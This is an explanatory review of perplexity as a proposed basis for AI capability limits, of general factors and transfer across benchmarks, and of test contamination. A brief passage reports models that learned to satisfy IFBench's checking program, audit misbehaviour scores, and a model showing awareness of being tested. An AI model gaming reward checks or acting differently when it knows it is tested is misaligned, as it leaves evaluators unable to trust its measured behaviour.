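In late 2026, the relation between loss and capability became a policy question. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats a language model as a compressor of text and regards progress in compression as the main source of its other abilities. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed perplexity as a measure for agreed limits on AI capability. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

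The case for perplexity is that it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It might give them early warning of abilities that no test yet covers.

OpenAI published the losses of its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of unseen text from its own program code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. However, these abilities became associated with particular losses only after the models existed. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the researcher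 Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 lists these values, among others:

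| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
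| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' loss figures are not comparable, because each company used its own text and units. The index scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested the publicly available versions of OpenAI's models.

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, though its loss was barely different. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but no ceiling.

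The same table also shows why OpenAI finds the measure attractive. At both companies, the big drops in loss during 2026 came with big gains on the index. Those models probably had better reinforcement learning too, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from pretraining. Even among recent Claude models, a lower loss did not always come with a higher score. Anthropic's internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower on the index.

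Loss and measured capability have also improved at different rates over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The ECI did not speed up as much. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. Perplexity measures one prediction at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had received less review than its usual reports.

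Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily inflate their loss without weakening the finished product, by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining or adding other goals to the training. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a high one does the developer little harm. A poor score on an index of useful abilities is harder to fake, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

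The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models. Kaplan considers this riskier because a model can learn bad behaviour from a flaw in one reward, as with the models that learned to satisfy IFBench's checking program. Anthropic's audits of four Claude models offer some support, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

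In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if perplexity reached a limit. He studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained version. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace would remain, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

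Ivanov also addressed the concern that newer models might look better in OpenAI's figures simply because developers had trained them on more code. He measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The choice of text hardly changed his estimate. This supports broad comparisons between general models, but the shift that Lourie and colleagues found shows that the choice can still matter for single tasks.

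Ivanov concluded that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result carries over to the leading closed models. A real cap might slow progress by less, because developers would move effort from pretraining to methods the cap does not cover.

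## When a model gets better at one task, does it get better at others?

The capability index that Kaplan and Ivanov compared with loss reduces dozens of benchmark scores to one number per model. This is possible because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. The correlation is even stronger than the one psychologists find between people's test scores, but it doesn't prove that training a model on one task makes it better at another. Experiments that test this directly have given mixed results.

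### How a table of scores becomes a general factor

*Factor analysis* starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. It looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why the rows differ:

1. *Standardise the scores.* Subtract each test's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that hard and easy tests count equally.
2. *Compute the correlations.* For each pair of tests, measure how closely the scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means perfectly, and 0 means not at all.
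3. *Fit a factor.* Assume that each model has one hidden ability and that each test has a *loading*, the correlation between that ability and the test score. If the ability accounts for everything two tests share, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.
4. *Look for more factors.* Repeat the search on whatever correlation remains. *Parallel analysis* keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors that random numbers produce in a table of the same size.

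Suppose that mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.72, mathematics and reading at 0.63, and coding and reading at 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 on mathematics, 0.8 on coding and 0.7 on reading reproduces all three correlations, because each is the product of two loadings (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for example). Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor explains, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. A single factor that explains most of the differences between models across many tests is called a *general factor*.

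*Principal component analysis* is a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. It doesn't separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so its percentages are higher. In this example, the first component would account for about 76% of the variance.

### How much do the scores have in common?

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models from a public repository, after removing thousands of near-duplicates. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variance. The models' results also showed a smaller factor covering knowledge and reading.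 Scores on the general factor rose steeply with model size up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

The comparison with people probably overstates the strength of the models' general factor. Some of the models' tests had thousands of questions, which reduces noise and so raises correlations. On the six tests with the fewest questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a human intelligence battery, because all of them used text and most came from MMLU.

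*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in eight benchmark measures across 77 pretrained models, and the first three together for about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained more ability than others from the same compute.

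### One scale for all benchmarks

Few models have taken every test, and old tests become too easy for new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around both problems by assuming that one number, C, describes each model. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. On a benchmark with D = 2.0 and α = 3, GPT-4, with an estimated C of 1.60, should score about 23%, and GPT-5, with an estimated C of 2.65, about 88%. The formula can place two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

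Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The research group Epoch AI uses a rescaled version for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The remaining errors varied by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same contrast with principal component analysis. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Models that scored high on the second, which was barely larger than chance would produce, tended to do well at operating computers and office tasks, and poorly on video and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and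 the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The first component explains less of the variation in scores here than in Ruan's study, perhaps because these benchmarks cover more varied tasks. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

### Why correlation is not proof of transfer

*Transfer* means that learning one task improves performance on another. Suppose that developers release two models a year, and that they improve mathematics and coding with separate training data, so that neither skill helps the other:

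| Model | Year | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2025 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.92, but within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. The overall correlation is high only because developers improved both skills over time.

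Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Training on material that resembles the tests could also raise many scores together.

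The range of models in a sample also affects the correlations. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. It warned that a sample ranging from GPT-2 to recent models will produce high correlations between almost any two benchmarks, because models so far apart in time rank in the same order on nearly everything.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied public results on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it tracked model size. To remove the effect of size, Kearns subtracted from each score the part that the model's parameter count predicted. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so models of similar size that did well on one task still tended to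 do well on others.

The dominant factor was less robust than that correlation. Parallel analysis supported keeping five factors. When Kearns rescaled the scores to stretch differences near the top and bottom of each test, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes the disappearance of the dominant factor to a model that includes parameter count, but the rescaling alone produced almost the same split.

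*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release date instead of size because developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts. Its data came from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot, which had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. Release date explained about half the variation in that factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to more than 30 points.

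Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict a benchmark left out of the analysis. The four targets were "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid professional work or tasks with several steps and software tools. The average of the other 11 scores explained 77% of the variation in the targets, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors also did better on most of the eight academic benchmarks. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees. So the general factor contains most of the information in a table of scores, but probably not all of it.

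Correcting for model size or date can remove too much. If larger models improve at everything because they learn one general skill, correcting for size also removes the evidence of that skill. Zhu makes the same point about date, since later models really are better.

Among the eight GPT-3 models, the larger ones did better at translation, arithmetic and factual questions without separate training for each. Next-token prediction therefore improves many skills together. But the training text contained examples of many of those skills, so the result does not show that learning one helps with another.

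### Training on one subject and testing on others

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model on one subject and measuring how its performance on others changes. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems only. They trained one to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. They trained the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

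| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
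| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved results on every other test in the table, although the gains on medicine and following precise instructions were small. Imitation improved mathematics nearly as much but damaged several other skills. Huan and colleagues saw the same contrast among more than 20 published reasoning models, though those models also differed in many other ways.

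Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does, because the model learns from text it already tends to write. Measurements of the model's internal vectors and token probabilities support this. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted the probabilities of words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation shifted the probabilities of many kinds of words, including some with no bearing on the problem.

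The gains may overstate how much ability transferred between tasks. Qwen3-14B-Base had no instruction tuning, and its scores of about 10% on ACPBench and CoQA may mean that it often failed to answer in the required form. Training may have raised these scores partly by teaching the model to finish with a clear answer. Similarly, a fall to 2.3% on HaluEval may reflect badly formed answers as well as lost ability.

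Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, covered more subjects. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six areas at a time: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and simulation (working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it). They then tested each model on all six areas.

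Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training examples came from another area, but they improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only with examples from the same area. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining data includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any kind of reasoning can bring out what a model has already learned about them. Models have learned less that would help with unusual puzzles. Training on other subjects also helped much less with hard contest problems than with easy ones.

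Another test, which gives a model many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, supports this account. On contest mathematics, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, which suggests that training mainly helped the model find more often the solutions it could already find. On logic puzzles about which person lives in which house, training let both this model and the larger one solve problems that the original models missed even with many attempts. The larger trained model also kept its lead over the original in mathematics, so the pattern depends on model size.

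Cheng and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, GURU, on all six areas and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model built from the same Qwen2.5 network with a focus on mathematics:

| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero | GURU |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.5 | 34.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 22.0 | 29.3 |
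| HiTab (questions about tables) | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 0.5 | 45.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 38.3 | 55.5 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero was better than GURU at mathematics and science but failed almost all of the logic puzzles. GURU had been trained on that kind of puzzle, and part of the gap may come from training on the answer format. Even so, Open-Reasoner-Zero's strong mathematical reasoning did not measurably carry over to the puzzles.

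Harder training material can also reduce transfer. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture of difficulties raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, from 82.3 to 73.1. Training on all six areas together did about as well in each area as training on that area alone, so developers can broaden a model without much loss if they have examples for each area.

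Both studies used Qwen models, and Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that these models improve at mathematics unusually easily, sometimes even when trained with random rewards. Gains in other models may transfer less or in different directions.

Transfer can also fail when the skill stays the same and only the form of the input changes. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor in 156 models, then gave ten recent models adapted versions of psychological tests. In one, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes it has already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when text accompanied the image, though the text added no information. The format made no significant difference for the human participants.

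### Tasks that a program cannot check

All these reinforcement learning experiments used tasks whose answers could be scored automatically. Much paid work cannot be scored this way, so models may improve faster on tasks where success is easy to check than on open-ended ones.

There is some evidence that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results are from one point in time, so they don't show whether the gap between these tasks and others is growing.

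Training a model on checkable rewards can improve one skill while making others worse. Tülu 3 learned to meet constraints, but the general quality of its answers fell. Adding a reward for quality reversed most of that decline, so the choice of reward had caused it.

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Some forecasters extrapolate this horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that their estimates at 80% success are 33 times the horizon OpenAI reported for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. The difference grew between June and October 2026 because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened more slowly than the extrapolation predicted.

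Part of that difference comes from extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is the model's ability. Overestimating C by one unit, a little less than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, therefore makes the estimated horizon about 40 times too long. Internal work also differs from benchmark tasks in its messier instructions and unfamiliar code, as well as in whether a program can check it.

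The best evidence against a separate set of open-ended abilities comes from Zhu's economic benchmarks, which correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with each other and did not form a factor of their own. One of them, GDPval, is based on professional tasks and rates models on a relative scale instead of counting correct answers. However, programs can check success on some of the others, such as the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench.

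Scores on two kinds of task can also be highly correlated while the gap between them grows, because standardising the scores removes their levels. Suppose three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 on checkable tasks, and 10, 25 and 40 on open-ended ones. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, while the gap between them grows from 10 points to 40.

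## How much of the measured ability comes from tests or task types already seen?

Models may also do well on many benchmarks because their training data contained the test questions, or material very much like them. Suppose the pump firm publishes 200 of its sorted notes as a test. Later models could score higher on it for any of three reasons:

- *Test contamination*: the training data includes the 200 notes and their categories, so a model can remember the answers.
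- *Task contamination*: the training data includes other notes sorted in the same way. The test notes are new to the model, but its zero-shot score no longer shows what it can do without labelled examples.
- *Training on the test task*: the developer has the model practise a common type of test, such as choosing among lettered answers, knowing that others will evaluate the model that way.

Developers try to avoid test contamination. Practising a type of task breaks no rule, and instruction tuning is largely practice of this kind, but it distorts comparisons when one model has had much more of it than another. Researchers look for these problems in several ways:

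| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training text for strings from the test | Copied questions | Reworded questions, and everything in unpublished training data |
| Compare the meaning of training and test items | Reworded questions | Matches outside the part of the data searched |
| Have the model recite test items or produce task examples | Memorised text | Text that the model saw but cannot recite |
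| Compare datasets from before and after the training data ended | Effects of any kind of exposure | The cause, since newer datasets may also be harder |
| Give all models the same practice before testing | Unequal practice | Which training data gave a model its head start |

### Copies and near-copies of test questions

Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they made a "clean" version of each benchmark by dropping every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. This removed more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed on the clean versions.

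Many of the matches were harmless. The check flagged over 90% of the questions in three reading tests, but in every case Brown and colleagues inspected, the training text contained only the passage and not the question with its answer. The Winograd test was really contaminated, as 132 of its questions had appeared in training, and the score fell by 2.6% on the clean version. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score fell by 3 points. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar fall, so the questions left in the clean version may have been harder. The method cannot rule out such differences in difficulty.

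It also misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for *semantic duplicates*, training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They searched 1% of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and all the data from its later training stages. For each test question, they retrieved the items closest in meaning and had another model judge a sample of them. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The best published filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of about half of the logic test ZebraLogic, an error that Olmo's developers have since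 fixed.

Some duplication is unavoidable. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do all the time, and a developer could hardly remove every example of it from the training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves. It stayed at about 28% on TrueDetective, a related test, though this is weak evidence that the gains don't transfer, because the model started near chance. The researchers use the term *shallow generalisation* for gains that extend to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Other benchmarks gave different results. Duplicates of MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, while duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised accuracy even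 on ZebraLogic.

They then tested a more realistic number of duplicates. In their search, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP exercise were true duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training items. When they added duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions at that rate, accuracy on the other questions was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training in all three models. This probably overstates the effect for less common kinds of question. MuSR had no natural duplicates in the data, and the added ones made up 5% of the training set, which the models went through ten times.

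Developers can check small training sets more thoroughly for overlap with tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared each of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meanings. Nobody has done the same for the whole pretraining text of a leading model.

### Tables that models know by heart

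In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised well-known tables of data. They gave the models some rows to continue, or hid one unusual value for them to fill in. GPT-4 could reproduce the whole of Iris, a table of flower measurements. Success is proof of memorisation, because nobody can guess random measurements digit by digit, but failure is only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised the table.

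They then gave GPT-4 20 labelled rows and had it label new ones, with the data in four forms. The first form was the original. In the second, they altered unimportant digits and disguised names and identifiers. In the third, they also reworded the column names and rounded the numbers. In the fourth, they removed the column names and rescaled the numbers. The table gives the percentage correct:

| Table | Memorised? | Original | Altered | Reworded | No names or scale |
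|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (who survived) | yes | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Wine (type of wine) | yes | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| Iris (species of flower) | yes | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| ACS Income (high or low income) | no | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| FICO (credit data) | no | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 |
| ACS Travel (commuting) | no | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 |

Accuracy on the memorised tables fell by about 6 points on average when the data no longer looked familiar, but there was no such drop on the new tables. GPT-4 beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on three of five memorised tables in their original form and on none of the new ones.

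The last column shows a different effect. GPT-4 also did much worse on new tables without column names, so it had been using general knowledge, for example about which jobs pay well. Using such knowledge is a legitimate skill, but it differs from learning a rule from the 20 rows. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, lists contamination among the reasons language models have seemed to match specialised methods on structured data.

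Forecasts gave even clearer evidence of memorisation. When GPT-4 predicted the next day's value of the NASDAQ share index, its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which was covered by its training data, and 1.30% for 2022, which was not. Repeating the previous day's value would have given a smaller error in 2022, 1.20%.

### Datasets from before and after the training cutoff

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested 12 models, including GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets. Models beat the *majority baseline*, the score from always giving the most common answer, far more often on datasets released before their training data ended. Fine-tuned models did about as well on the newer datasets as on the older ones, so the newer datasets did not seem to be harder.

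Li and Flanigan also asked the models to produce examples of each task, and treated success as a sign of contamination. They found no such sign in 51 combinations of a model and a newer dataset. The model significantly beat the majority baseline in only one of these combinations, with or without demonstrations.

This result is less damaging to few-shot learning than it sounds. The examples did not have to match real training data, and a model that understands a task can make up examples of it. The test excluded five combinations, all involving GPT-3.5 or its two immediate predecessors, which were among the strongest models in the study. Half of the 12 models had no instruction tuning.

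Direct searches of the training data gave mixed results too. The training data for Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned on ChatGPT conversations, contained 33 examples resembling RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher on it than LLaMA. But Alpaca scored 24.2% higher than LLaMA on a dataset for which the search found no examples. The study is good evidence that older datasets overstated these models' ability, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't do new tasks.

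### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, accepted that developers will prepare models for known tests and tried to even out the preparation. They compared 56 pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters, using the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the chance level, C the pretraining compute and c the point at which scores begin to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones,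 and the lead disappeared.

On MMLU, newer models lead in the usual format, which lists four lettered answers and has the model pick a letter. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the answers themselves, the newer models had no significant lead. On HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, the newer models gained a lead only when the researchers converted the questions to the lettered format. This suggests that the newer models were mostly better at multiple-choice questions, and that memorised MMLU answers were probably not the main cause of their lead. The GSM8K results are less clear, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the test format.

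The same practice weakens some claims about emergence. Without it, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU until training compute reached about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 17 times less. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses the effect of such fine-tuning on small models to forecast when an ability will appear in larger models that have not been fine-tuned.

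### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs, and models must write fixes that pass hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

Many of the benchmark's hidden tests reject correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

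The second fault is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns per problem, and all three could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem text. Contamination can also help a model pass a faulty test. One test required an "edit_only" parameter that the problem description did not call for. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes, which could help it pass where an equally skilled programmer would fail. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to scores.

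OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of these problems were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some of the broken problems, perhaps because some tests were lax enough to accept incomplete fixes.

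### Tests built to be new

Other researchers try to avoid the problem by writing tasks that no training text should contain. The best-known are the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, a few pairs of coloured grids follow an unstated rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The model must find out by trial what its actions do and what counts as winning. Its score also depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median for human players who completed the level.

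At launch, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, people solved the games reliably, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%. By 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave that model the record with 30.2%. The following scores, in per cent, are from ARC Prize's *Results* for September to November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
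|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |

Part of the rise comes from a change in how ARC Prize runs the test. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the second. The lower score is the fairer comparison with the launch scores, and it is still far higher than they were. In the second set-up, the model needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels.

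ARC Prize keeps the scored games partly private, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. Developers can still practise on the public games or build similar ones, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much they did. In the bottom rows of the table, Inkling 2 Small nearly matches the leaders on ARC-AGI-1 but fails almost completely on ARC-AGI-3. That may be because the newer test is much harder, or because developers have had far longer to prepare for the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

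CL-bench tests models on new material supplied in the prompt, such as a fictional legal system, the rules of an invented game or an unfamiliar financial instrument. It has 1,899 tasks, and an answer counts only if it meets all of the task's criteria, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*. In the first tests, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Because each task has about 17 criteria, a model that met each one 92% of the time could still score this low. GPT-5.1 is also several generations behind the models in the table above.

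Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested models on problems in obscure programming languages, such as Brainfuck and Whitespace, which have at least 1,000 times fewer public code collections than Python. Models that scored 85–95% on standard programming tests scored 0–11% on equivalent problems in these languages, and solved none above the easiest level. *EsoLang-Bench*, a workshop version of the study, reported that demonstrations did not significantly help. An earlier study of four other obscure languages, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, found large gains when the prompt included a few solved problems that closely resembled the new one.

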